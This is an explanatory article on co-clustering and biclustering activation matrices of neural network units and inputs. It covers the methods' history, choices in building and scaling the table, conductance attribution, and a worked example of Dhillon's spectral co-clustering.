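# Co-clustering neurons and inputs to find blocks of co-activating units in neural networks

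## What it means to cluster neurons and inputs together

Co-clustering groups the rows and columns of a table of numbers at the same time, so that each group of rows is matched with the columns on which those rows show similar patterns. Statisticians had a version of it by the early 1970s, and researchers in genetics and text mining took it up around 2000. Neural network researchers apply it to a table whose rows are a network's units and whose columns are inputs, to find which units activate together and on which inputs.

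### Units, activations and the table

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many *units*. A unit can be a neuron, a channel in an image network, or one dimension of the hidden state (the list of numbers that some networks carry along as they read a text). For a given input, each unit computes one number, its *activation*, from the numbers in earlier layers. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* denotes the activation by $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the weights learned in training. Because $\theta$ is fixed after training, the activation then depends only on the input, and anyone with a copy of the network can tabulate it.

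Different units respond to different features of the input. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes an image network of about ten layers with hundreds of neurons in each, where one neuron might respond to a dog's ear and another, in an earlier layer, to a high-contrast vertical line. Recording every unit's response to every input in a set gives the *activation matrix* $A$, which has one row per unit and one column per input. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the response of unit $i$ to input $j$.

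Here is a toy example. The numbers are invented, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described these kinds of unit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

| Unit | Taxi | Beagle | Bus | Spaniel | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Wheel | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Curve | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Floppy ear | 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Window | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 8 |

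It is hard to see much in that. Now put the vehicles next to each other, put the dogs next to each other, and move the rows to match:

| Unit | Taxi | Bus | Van | Beagle | Spaniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | **8** | **7** | **9** | 0 | 1 |
| Window | **7** | **9** | **8** | 1 | 0 |
| Snout | 0 | 1 | 0 | **9** | **8** |
| Floppy ear | 1 | 0 | 0 | **7** | **9** |
| Curve | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

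Only the order has changed, but two patches of high numbers now stand out. Each patch is a *block*, a set of units paired with a set of inputs to which those units respond similarly, and usually strongly. The wheel and window units form a block with the three vehicles, and the snout and ear units form one with the two dogs. The curve unit belongs to neither block because it responds about equally to everything.

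The names in the margins make this example easy. In a real table, the units have only index numbers and the inputs may have no useful labels, so the algorithm can use only the values in the table. Real tables are also too large to sort by eye. The Google Research team, for example, collected activations from one million images.

### One-way clustering, co-clustering and biclustering

The older way to find groups in a table is *one-way clustering*, which groups only the units, or only the inputs, by how similar they are across the whole table. For example, it groups the wheel and window units together because their rows are similar across all five photographs. The inputs serve only as coordinates for this comparison, so the analyst must then work out what each group of units responds to.

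Madeira and Oliveira, in their 2004 survey *Biclustering Algorithms for Biological Data Analysis*, define clusters and biclusters as pairs of a set of rows and a set of columns. Let $X$ be the set of all rows and $Y$ the set of all columns. A cluster of rows is a pair $(I, Y)$, where $I$ is a subset of rows that behave similarly across every column. A cluster of columns is a pair $(X, J)$, where $J$ is a subset of columns that behave similarly across every row. A bicluster is a pair $(I, J)$, where the rows in $I$ behave similarly across the columns in $J$, and vice versa. They call row or column clusters a global model of the data and a bicluster a local one. Depending on the method, behaving similarly can mean having equal values, unusually high values, or values that rise and fall together.

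Authors often use "co-clustering" and "biclustering" interchangeably. Madeira and Oliveira list "co-clustering" as another name for biclustering. So does *Biclustering*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, which also lists "two-mode clustering", "block clustering" and several more. Here, the terms refer to two different kinds of method. *Co-clustering* methods assign every unit and every input to a group at the same time. *Biclustering* methods search for individual blocks, which may overlap and need not cover the table.

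A co-clustering method has to assign the curve unit to a cluster, so a tiny difference in the numbers will determine whether it is grouped with the vehicles or the dogs. If it is grouped with the vehicles, a reader may mistake it for a vehicle unit. A biclustering method can leave it out, but needs a rule for when to do so, and the blocks it returns depend on that rule.

### Three patterns a method may look for

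Every method assumes something about how the blocks are arranged in the table. Madeira and Oliveira list eight possible arrangements of several blocks, and three of them are enough to distinguish the main methods.

In a *block-diagonal* structure, each group of units has exactly one group of inputs, and the two are active only with each other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 9 & 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 9 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

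Without its curve row, the toy table has this pattern. It is the easiest pattern to read, since each block shows which units activate together and on which inputs. But it requires as many groups of units as groups of inputs, and no unit can belong to two blocks. Madeira and Oliveira note that such an ideal ordering will seldom exist in real data.

A *checkerboard* structure drops the one-to-one pairing. Every group of units has its own typical level on every group of inputs:

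$$\begin{pmatrix} 7 & 7 & 2 & 2 & 5 & 5 \\ 7 & 7 & 2 & 2 & 5 & 5 \\ 1 & 1 & 8 & 8 & 4 & 4 \\ 1 & 1 & 8 & 8 & 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two groups of units and three groups of inputs give six blocks here, and each unit belongs to three of them. Blocks with low or medium activation also count as findings. Yuval Kluger and colleagues, in *Spectral Biclustering of Microarray Data* (2003), looked for this pattern in cancer data because they reasoned that tumours of one type share a set of genes with raised activity and another set with lowered activity. They also pointed out that genes with high activity in every sample, or samples with high activity across every gene, can hide the blocks until the analyst rescales the table.

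The loosest arrangement has *separate overlapping blocks*:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 8 & 8 & 0 & 8 & 8 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 8 & 8 \\ 2 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second unit is in two blocks, one with the first unit on inputs 1 and 2, and the other with the third unit on inputs 4 and 5. The fourth unit and the third input are in no block. With more blocks, there may be no single ordering of rows and columns that shows them all as solid rectangles, in which case the analyst has to read them as lists of units and inputs.

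Real networks contain units like the one in the second row. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle feature, they generated images that strongly activate the unit, and found that it responds to several different things: the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call such units polysemantic. A method that requires a block-diagonal table has to assign this unit to either cats or cars, which loses the fact that it responds to both.

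### Where the methods came from

Most authors trace the idea to the statistician John Hartigan, who in 1972 published a technique for clustering the cases and the variables of a data table simultaneously. He called it direct clustering, and he gave as its main advantage that one could interpret the clusters directly on the data: a block is a patch of the table, and one can go and look at the numbers in it. (There were precursors. Morgan and Sonquist had an algorithm for splitting data into sets of roughly constant value in 1963.)

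Hartigan's algorithm cuts the table into smaller and smaller blocks and judges each by how far its entries stray from their own average:

$$\mathrm{VAR}(I, J) = \sum_{i \in I,\, j \in J} (a_{ij} - a_{IJ})^2$$

where $a_{IJ}$ is the mean of the block. For the toy table as a whole this comes to about 307. For the wheel and window units on the three vehicles, it is 4. The measure has an obvious hole, which Madeira and Oliveira spell out: a block of one cell always scores a perfect zero, so left to itself the procedure would chop the table into single cells. Hartigan therefore fixed the number of blocks in advance. The choice of how many blocks to ask for has troubled users of these methods ever since.

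Hartigan made modest claims for the results of clustering. In his 1975 textbook, *Clustering Algorithms*, he recommended using it routinely in the early stages of describing data, to summarize many variables as a histogram summarizes one.

The method became widely known through genetics. By the late 1990s, laboratories could measure the expression of thousands of genes at once (how much messenger RNA a cell makes from each gene) and repeat the measurement under different conditions. In *Biclustering of Expression Data*, Cheng and Church (2000) analyzed a yeast table of 2,884 genes by 17 conditions and a human table of 4,026 genes by 96 conditions. They took the word "biclustering" from a 1996 book by Boris Mirkin and introduced a new score that favors blocks whose genes rise and fall together. They also let blocks overlap, because one gene may take part in several pathways that are not always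 active at the same time.

Cheng and Church also proved that finding the largest square block that meets a given score is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that can guarantee the answer in reasonable time on large tables. They left open whether finding the block of largest area was also NP-hard. Madeira and Oliveira reported in 2004 that it is, even for a table of zeros and ones. The number of possible blocks grows quickly with the size of the table, because a block can combine any non-empty set of rows with any non-empty set of columns. A table of five rows and five columns contains 961 possible blocks, and a table of twenty by twenty contains about 1.1 trillion. Nearly all practical algorithms are therefore heuristics, which return a good set of blocks without guaranteeing that it is the best one.

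The third strand came from text mining. Dhillon (2001), in *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning*, started with a table of which words occur in which documents and clustered the words and documents simultaneously, using the singular vectors of a rescaled version of the table. The words in each cluster then indicate what its documents are about.

### From genes and words to units

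A table of units by inputs resembles these two. In all three, the rows are a large set of parts, the columns are occasions on which those parts may be active, and each entry records how strongly a part was active. The researcher also expects the same sort of structure. Madeira and Oliveira recommend biclustering when only a few genes take part in a process, when the process runs only under some conditions, or when one gene serves several processes. With units in place of genes and inputs in place of conditions, this is a fair description of what Olah and colleagues saw in InceptionV1. They found families of units that each respond to a narrow range of features. Most of these units are inactive on most images, and some respond to two or three unrelated features.

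The first limit of the comparison with genetics is where the columns come from. A geneticist has only the samples that the laboratory could obtain. With an artificial network, researchers can record the responses of all neurons to arbitrarily many inputs, which Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists as the first advantage of studying such networks. They can also make inputs to order. To study curve detectors, Olah and his colleagues drew synthetic curves at different angles, rotated photographs gradually until one unit stopped responding and its neighbour responded instead, and optimised images from scratch to excite a single unit.

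The blocks depend on the chosen inputs as well as on the network. Without the beagle and the spaniel, the snout and ear rows of the toy table would contain only scattered zeros and ones, and their block would disappear, even though the network had not changed. Someone who had only ever shown this network vehicles would conclude that two of its five units did nothing. Two analysts using different photographs may therefore find different blocks in the same network without either having made a mistake.

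The other limit is that neural networks are easier to experiment on than word counts or genes. A table of word counts is a fixed record, and switching off a gene takes laboratory work on living cells. Anyone who has a network's weights can silence a unit, run the same photographs through again and compare the outputs, as often as they like. Olah and colleagues went further with the curve detectors. They used their understanding of how the detectors worked to set all the weights for a replacement by hand, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

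The activation matrix shows which units respond together, but not whether they work together. A wheel unit and a window unit might both feed a car detector in the next layer, or they might have no common use and respond to the same photographs only because vehicles have both wheels and windows. The matrix would be the same in either case. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to trace the weights that lead out of the units, or switch the units off and see whether the network can still recognise a taxi.

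## Building the table of units and inputs

Analysts who study the same network with the same photographs can build different tables. They may treat each photograph or each small patch of it as an input. For each unit, they may record how strongly it fired or how much it contributed to the network's output. They may also rescale the numbers differently. These choices limit the blocks that a clustering algorithm can find.

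### What counts as an input

The simplest table for an image network has one column per photograph, so anyone can check a block by looking at its photographs. But a photograph usually shows several things. If many of the taxi photographs also show a dog, units that respond to wheels and units that respond to snouts will activate on the same columns, even though they respond to different parts of the picture.

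Patches avoid some of this. In an experiment on the image network VGG16, *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) treats each position in a layer's grid as a separate data point. But patches overlap. At layer 31, each position covers a 212 by 212 pixel region of a 448 by 448 image, so neighbouring columns describe nearly the same pixels. These near-duplicates can make a block look better supported than it is.

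For text, the smallest input is a token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. "Bank" in a sentence about rivers and "bank" in a sentence about loans then get separate columns. The alternative is one column per word, averaged over contexts, which is roughly what the tool RNNVis does for recurrent networks with its "expected response". The table shrinks a great deal, but a unit that responds at 8 to one "bank" in ten now has the same entry, 0.8, as a unit that responds weakly to all of them. (With language models the rows are open to choice too, since many researchers use learned features in place of neurons.)

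Averaging by class goes further and gives all the taxis one column. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) presents such a table, where each cell holds a neuron's average activation over the images of one class. The first design drew each neuron's activation as a size, but the experts who tried it could not compare what neurons did for different classes, and they preferred the matrix. However, class averages can only show groups that follow the labels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found a filter (or channel) that responds to glare in photographs with different labels. Averaging by class would scatter those photographs over many columns, and a "glare" block could disappear.

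A neuron-by-class matrix can hold counts instead of average activations. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018) builds one for VGG16 from ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, by taking the 100 images that activate each neuron most and counting how many fall into each class. Suppose a neuron responds at 9.0 to each of 100 taxis and at 8.9 to each of 100 buses. Its class averages are 9.0 and 8.9, but its counts are 100 and 0. Every row also adds up to 100, however weakly the neuron fires, so the counts don't measure its overall strength.

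Sadeghi found that neurons in early layers respond to many classes, while most neurons in later layers respond to few. But the top 100 images are less than 0.01% of the collection, so a late neuron whose row covers few classes may still respond moderately to many others.

### What goes in the cell

The entries in the table are usually raw activations, which take only one run of the network per input. In an image network, a channel produces a number at every position of a grid, and the analyst must reduce these to one. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), a tool for visualising image networks, takes the maximum to measure how strongly a feature is present, because a mean may dampen it. Suppose that, on a 14 by 14 grid, a dog's ear activates its channel at 9 in one position and 0 elsewhere, while grass activates another channel at 2 everywhere. The ear channel has a maximum of 9 and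 a mean of about 0.05, and the grass channel has 2 for both, so the ear ranks first by maximum but second by mean. The mean is the better choice when it matters how much of the picture a feature covers.

A yes/no entry is cruder. It is 1 if the unit's activation is above some threshold and 0 if not. This stops a few huge values from dominating, and some biclustering algorithms require binary entries. But units rarely switch cleanly between on and off. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports the activations of a VGG16 neuron by percentile: 3.40 to 3.71 on the top 0.05% of images, 2.23 to 2.84 between the top 0.5% and 5%, and 0.30 to 2.23 between 5% and 50%. With a threshold at the top 0.5%, images with activations of 2.8 and 0.3 both become 0.

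The threshold can vary within the table. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) counts how often two neurons are active together, treating a neuron as active when it is above its own average for the class. This makes strong and weak neurons comparable. But it would be a poor rule for a table of units by inputs, because it removes the differences between classes. A wheel unit with an activation of 8 on a taxi would get a 0 if its average for taxis were 8.5, while the same unit with an activation of 0.2 on a beagle would get a 1 if its average for beagles were 0.1.

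Hohman and colleagues set their threshold separately for each image. They divide each channel's maximum activation by the total for the image, then mark channels from the most active down until the marked channels account for 3% of the total. They decided against marking a fixed number of channels because that would still mark the runners-up when one channel dominates an image, and would leave out most of the active channels when many are about equally active. They then count each channel's marks by class. Because this procedure ranks channels within an image, rather than images within a neuron as Sadeghi does, a channel that never comes near the top gets a row of zeros, and one that is always near the top gets high counts for every class.

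### Conductance and other attribution scores

None of these entries shows whether a unit raised or lowered the network's score for an answer such as "taxi". In many image networks, a unit's output is never negative, but a positive output can still lower that score. An *attribution score* estimates how much a unit contributed in either direction. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed one called *conductance*.

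Let $F(x)$ be the network's score for one chosen output, say "taxi", on input $x$. Let $x'$ be a baseline input with nothing in it, such as a black image. The conductance of unit $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_{p} \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right|_{z(\alpha)} \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_p}\right|_{z(\alpha)} (x_p - x'_p) \, d\alpha$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels and $z(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is an image that moves in a straight line from black, at $\alpha = 0$, to the full photograph, at $\alpha = 1$. The first derivative is how much the score changes with the unit, and the second is how much the unit changes with the pixel.

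Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the chain rule removes the sum over pixels. With $n$ steps from $x^{(0)} = x'$ to $x^{(n)} = x$, this leaves

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y} \left( y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)}) \right)$$

We fade the photograph in from black, multiply the change in the unit's activation at each step by the score's sensitivity to that unit, and add up the results.

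In an invented example, the taxi score is twice the wheel unit's activation minus the snout unit's. A taxi with a dog in it activates the wheel unit at 3 and the snout unit at 4, and a black image activates neither. The activation table then holds 3 and 4, and the conductance table holds 6 and −4, which add up to 2, the change in the score. The conductances of all the units in a layer always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so an analyst can check each column of the conductance table against a known total.

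The fading matters because a score can stop growing before the photograph is fully faded in. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a unit $y = 2x$ whose effect on the output is capped at 1. (Their formula uses a maximum, but the example needs a minimum.) At $x = 1$ the cap already applies, so the derivative is zero, which makes the unit seem irrelevant. Conductance also counts the part of the path below the cap, so it gives the unit its full contribution of 1.

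An activation table shows which units respond to which inputs, whereas an attribution table shows which units moved the network's answer, and in which direction. If a window unit fires on every taxi but contributes nothing to the taxi score, it would share a block with the wheel unit in the activation table but have a row of zeros in the attribution table. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) gives some reason to expect such disagreements in practice. It found that grouping units by how they respond to inputs ("upstream" similarity) consistently produced different groups from grouping them by how they affect outputs ("downstream" similarity).

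Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared several scores with ablation. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they took each score's ten highest filters per photograph, removed them one at a time and measured the drop in the score for the predicted label. The correlation with that drop was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They point out that this test favors activation times gradient, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. The test may also understate the value of activation, because the 0.07 covers only filters that were already among the most active, and a correlation within such a narrow range can be low even if active filters matter more than silent ones. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which classifiers had to tell five classes apart from just five filters. They reached 69% accuracy on average with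 filters chosen by conductance, and 47% with filters chosen by activation.

Attribution scores depend on the baseline and on the chosen output. If the analyst uses the predicted label for each photograph, one column measures contributions to "taxi" and the next to "beagle". Conductance is also slow to compute. On a small network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues needed 564 seconds for conductance with ten steps and 15 seconds for DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with a baseline without integrating. In the second convolutional layer, DeepLIFT also better predicted the effect of resetting the 10% of neurons that changed most, with an average error of 146 against 256 for conductance. But DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Lu (2019), in *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN By Biclustering Task-specific Hidden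 Neurons*, used both conductance and DeepLIFT to build tables for biclustering.

### Scaling rows and columns

Units differ a great deal in range, and many clustering methods give more weight to units with larger numbers. Here is an invented table with one such unit:

| Unit | Taxi | Bus | Beagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Snout | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Brightness | 90 | 30 | 80 |

The squared distance between two photographs is the sum of the squared differences between their columns. It is 3,602 for the taxi and the bus but only 141 for the taxi and the beagle, so a method based on distance groups the taxi with the beagle. The brightness unit accounts for almost 99% of the variation within rows, so the other two units have little effect on the distances.

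The standard remedy is to turn each row into *z-scores*: subtract the row's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

| Unit | Taxi | Bus | Beagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.46 | 0.93 | −1.39 |
| Snout | −0.93 | −0.46 | 1.39 |
| Brightness | 0.89 | −1.40 | 0.51 |

Now taxi and bus are 5.7 apart, and taxi and beagle are 8.9 apart. The vehicles go together, but four of the nine entries have become negative, which some methods cannot handle. If the aim is only to compare inputs, we can divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. Subtracting a row's mean shifts every entry in that row by the same amount, so it does not change the distances between columns, and dividing alone creates no negative entries.

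Scaling by column corrects for inputs that excite every unit, such as a high-contrast photograph. The VGG16 experiment in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* rescales every data point to length 1, because the wide spread of the points otherwise led to "singular clusters". Column scaling does not correct for the brightness unit, which would still make up 83% to 96% of each column's total. It also gives every photograph equal weight, including those to which the network barely responds.

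Some methods scale rows and columns together. Debian's *_bicluster.py*, a copy of the scikit-learn code for spectral methods, contains three versions. The simplest divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column sums. In the table above, this shrinks the largest brightness entry from 18 times the largest wheel entry to about 2.4 times, without creating negative numbers. The "bistochastic" version repeats this step until all rows share one sum and all columns share another. The log version takes logarithms and subtracts the row and column averages. The result would be zero everywhere if each entry were a unit's strength times an image's strength, so nonzero values show responses that these strengths don't explain. Kluger and colleagues recommend the log version for their checkerboard method, but it cannot take a table in sparse format, which leaves out zeros, and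 activation tables often contain many zeros.

### Negative entries

Z-scores are one source of negative numbers. Attribution scores are another, and so are the hidden states of many recurrent networks. R Project's *nneg*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, lists four ways to remove them. Take a unit that responds at −3 to a beagle, 0 to a lamp and 3 to a taxi, in a table where −3 is the lowest entry:

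| Conversion | Beagle | Lamp | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Split: positive row | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Split: negative row | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift up by 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Clip at zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Taking absolute values discards the sign of the response, so the beagle and the taxi get the same value in the table even though the unit reacted to them in opposite ways. This is acceptable only if the question is whether the unit reacted at all.

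Splitting preserves the values, since subtracting the second row from the first restores the original. But the algorithm treats the two rows as unrelated units and may put them in different blocks. Analysts often want this because, with conductance, one row holds evidence for the output and the other holds evidence against it. Splitting also doubles the number of rows, and some may be nearly empty. In a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, for example, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most filters contributed to only one sentiment.

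Shifting keeps the order of the entries and the differences between them, but zero no longer means that a unit did not respond. The lamp's entry changes from 0 to 3, as does every entry of every silent unit. If the table also contains an outlier of −50, the three responses become 47, 50 and 53, which are almost equal for a method that works with proportions. Clipping discards the negative values.

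Debian's copy of the scikit-learn code passes its input through a function called `make_nonnegative` before scaling, and the file contains no warning about this. An analyst who supplies z-scores therefore clusters a different table from the one she built. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.SpectralCoclustering*, the method supports sparse tables only if they are already non-negative.

### Units that never fire or always fire

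A unit that never fires on the chosen inputs has a row of zeros, so its standard deviation is zero and it has no z-scores. In Debian's copy of the code, the row sum of zero causes a division by zero, which gives infinity. The code replaces only "not a number" entries, so the infinity remains. Multiplying it by the zeros in the row then produces invalid values, which should stop the run at a later check. It is better to remove such units first and keep a list of them. Other inputs may activate them, so "silent on these inputs" is a safer label than "dead".

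Nearly silent units cause more trouble because they raise no error. If a unit fires on exactly one of $n$ inputs, the z-score of that response is $\sqrt{n-1}$, however strong or weak the response is. With 10,001 photographs, the z-score is 100 whether the activation is 9 or 0.001. Requiring units to fire on a minimum number of inputs keeps these rows out of the table.

Other units respond at nearly the same level to every input, like the curve unit in the first toy table, whose activations were all 4 or 5. Its raw activations span 1, while the wheel unit's span 9. After conversion to z-scores, the spans are 2.0 and 2.4, so the curve unit's trivial variation looks about as large as the wheel unit's contrast between vehicles and dogs. One option is to drop units whose standard deviation is small relative to their mean (the ratio is 0.11 for the curve unit and 0.75 for the wheel unit). These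 units may still matter to the network, so they should be listed separately from the silent ones.

### What to record

To rebuild the table, another person needs:

- the network, the version of its weights, the layer, and whether the activations come from before or after the step that sets negative values to zero
- a list of the inputs, with their source, the number in each class, any duplicates, and how the analyst cropped or resized them
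- what one column stands for and, for averages or counts, what went into them
- how the analyst reduced a grid of positions to one number
- the threshold for yes/no entries, and whether it applies to the whole table, a unit, a class or an image
- for attribution scores, the method, the baseline, the chosen output and the number of steps
- the scaling formulas, in the order of use
- the treatment of negative entries, including anything the software did by itself, and the software version
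- the index numbers of all removed units and the rule that removed them

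## Spectral co-clustering step by step

Spectral co-clustering sorts the units and inputs of an activation matrix into paired groups. "Spectral" refers to the singular vectors the method uses to find these groups. Dhillon designed the method for tables of words and documents, whose entries are never negative, so a table of z-scores or attribution scores, which can contain negative values, must first go through one of the earlier conversions.

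### The table as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. We can represent an activation matrix $A$ as a graph with one node for each unit and one for each input. An edge of weight $A_{ij}$ joins unit $i$ to input $j$, unless the activation is zero. Every edge joins a unit to an input, so the graph is *bipartite*. It holds the same information as the matrix, so we can group units and inputs by cutting the graph into pieces, a problem mathematicians have long studied.

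Take this small table, with four units as rows and four inputs as columns:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 1 & 1 \\ 4 & 4 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 4 & 4 \\ 1 & 1 & 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The obvious split puts the first two units with the first two inputs, and the other two units with the other two inputs. Eight edges of weight 1 connect the two sets, so the *cut*, which is the total weight of the edges between them, is 8.

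Minimizing the cut is a bad target because it can isolate one weak unit and leave everything else in one group. Suppose the table had a fifth unit that responds at 0.5 to every input. Splitting off that unit alone gives a cut of 2, while the obvious split now gives a cut of 9.

The *normalised cut* fixes this by comparing the cut with the size of each set. Let $\mathrm{vol}(S)$ be the sum of the row totals of the units in $S$ and the column totals of the inputs in $S$. Then

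$$\mathrm{Ncut}(S, T) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(S,T)}{\mathrm{vol}(S)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(S,T)}{\mathrm{vol}(T)}$$

Isolating the weak unit now scores 2/2 + 2/82, or about 1.02, while the obvious split scores about 0.43. The weak unit's fraction is 1 because all its edges lead to inputs, which are all in the other set. The same is true of any set that contains only units. To score well, each set needs both units and inputs that those units respond to.

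In the original table, every row and column adds up to 10. Each set has two rows and two columns, so its volume is 40, and the normalised cut is 8/40 + 8/40 = 0.4. Each fraction, equal to 1/5, is also the probability of leaving the set if we pick one of its nodes with probability proportional to the node's total, then follow one of that node's edges with probability proportional to the edge's weight.

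Zha, He and colleagues proposed a very similar criterion in *Bipartite Graph Partitioning and Data Clustering* (2001), published the same year as Dhillon's. They also noted the criterion's link to correspondence analysis, which statisticians use to plot the rows and columns of a table of counts as points on one chart.

### From the cut to singular vectors

There are only 127 ways to split eight nodes into two non-empty sets, so a computer can try them all. For 500 units and 1,000 inputs, there are about $10^{451}$ ways. Dhillon describes the bipartitioning problem as NP-complete, so practical algorithms are heuristics here too.

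The way round this is to solve an easier problem. Give each unit $i$ a number $x_i$ and each input $j$ a number $y_j$. Every node in $S$ gets $\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(T)/\mathrm{vol}(S)}$, and every node in $T$ gets $-\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(S)/\mathrm{vol}(T)}$. Writing $r_i$ for the row totals and $c_j$ for the column totals, a little algebra shows that

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(S,T) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(x_i - y_j)^2}{\sum_i r_i x_i^2 + \sum_j c_j y_j^2}$$

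In the example, the numbers are 1 and −1. Each of the eight cut edges adds $1 \times 2^2 = 4$ to the numerator, for a total of 32. The denominator is 80, so the ratio is again 0.4.

The problem is hard because each node may take only one of two values. We therefore let each node take any real value, as long as the values still balance, with $\sum_i r_i x_i + \sum_j c_j y_j = 0$. Without this condition, giving every node the same value would score zero without separating the nodes into groups. The score now improves when a unit's value is close to the values of the inputs that excite it, and linear algebra finds the best values exactly.

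The solution comes from the rescaled matrix

$$A_n = D_1^{-1/2} A \, D_2^{-1/2}$$

where $D_1$ has the row totals on its diagonal and $D_2$ has the column totals. In other words, each entry becomes $A_{ij}/\sqrt{r_i c_j}$. A *singular pair* of $A_n$ is a vector $u$ over the units and a vector $v$ over the inputs, with a number $\sigma \geq 0$, the singular value, such that $A_n v = \sigma u$ and $A_n^T u = \sigma v$. The largest singular value is always 1, and its pair just encodes the row and column totals. The second pair gives the best placement, with $x = D_1^{-1/2}u$ and $y = D_2^{-1/2}v$, and its score is $1 - \sigma_2$.

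The easier problem allows every two-valued answer along with many others, so no split of the table can have a normalised cut below $1 - \sigma_2$. Subtracting this bound from the normalised cut of a given split shows how far that split could be from the best one.

The placement also has a plain reading. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_2} \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_i} \, y_j$$

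so a unit's coordinate is the average coordinate of the inputs, weighted by how strongly each excites the unit, and then stretched by $1/\sigma_2$. The inputs' coordinates are averages over the units in the same way.

### Dhillon's algorithm

For $k$ groups, the steps are:

1. Compute the row totals $D_1$ and the column totals $D_2$.
2. Form $A_n = D_1^{-1/2} A \, D_2^{-1/2}$.
3. Compute the first $1 + \ell$ singular pairs of $A_n$, where $\ell = \lceil \log_2 k \rceil$.
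4. Discard the first pair, which gives every node the same coordinate after rescaling.
5. Rescale the remaining vectors and stack them into one matrix, with the units on top and the inputs below:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} D_1^{-1/2} U \\ D_2^{-1/2} V \end{pmatrix}$$

6. Run k-means on all the rows of $Z$ together.

K-means starts with $k$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Units and inputs that end up in the same cluster form a block.

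The logarithm in step 3 comes from the idea that each vector can split the nodes into a high side and a low side, so $\ell$ vectors can distinguish up to $2^\ell$ groups. By this rule, ten groups need four vectors. The rule keeps the number of vectors small, but real vectors may not divide the groups so neatly.

On the 4 by 4 table every total is 10, so $A_n$ is $A/10$. Multiplying it by $(1,1,1,1)$ returns the same vector, which gives the first pair, with $\sigma_1 = 1$. Multiplying it by $(1,1,-1,-1)$ gives $0.4 + 0.4 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.6$ in the first two places and −0.6 in the last two, so $\sigma_2 = 0.6$. The other singular values are zero. For two groups we keep only the second pair. Scaled to length 1, both of its vectors are $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, and dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ puts the first two units and the first two inputs at 0.158, and the others at −0.158. K-means then puts the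 points at 0.158 in one group and those at −0.158 in the other. The normalised cut of this split equals the lower bound, $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so none of the other 126 splits has a lower one.

Now add a fifth unit that responds at 5 to every input. Its row total is 20, and the column totals rise to 15.

| Node | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | 0.158 |
| Inputs 1 and 2 | 0.129 |
| Unit 5 | 0 |
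| Inputs 3 and 4 | −0.129 |
| Units 3 and 4 | −0.158 |

The new unit sits at zero because the inputs that excite it average out to zero. Like the curve unit in the first toy table, it still has to go into a group, but it is equally far from both, so the starting centres or a rounding error will determine which one it joins. Either way, the normalised cut is about 0.62, compared with a bound of 0.51.

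It also weakens the evidence for the other units. A third of every input's total now goes to a unit that does not distinguish between inputs, and $\sigma_2$ drops from 0.6 to $6/\sqrt{150}$, or about 0.49. With ten such units it would be about 0.24, even though the original four rows are unchanged. An analyst can catch these units by looking at the coordinates before running k-means, or remove them when building the table.

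### The pairing that the method imposes

Because k-means clusters the units and inputs together, the result is always block-diagonal, whether or not the network has that structure.

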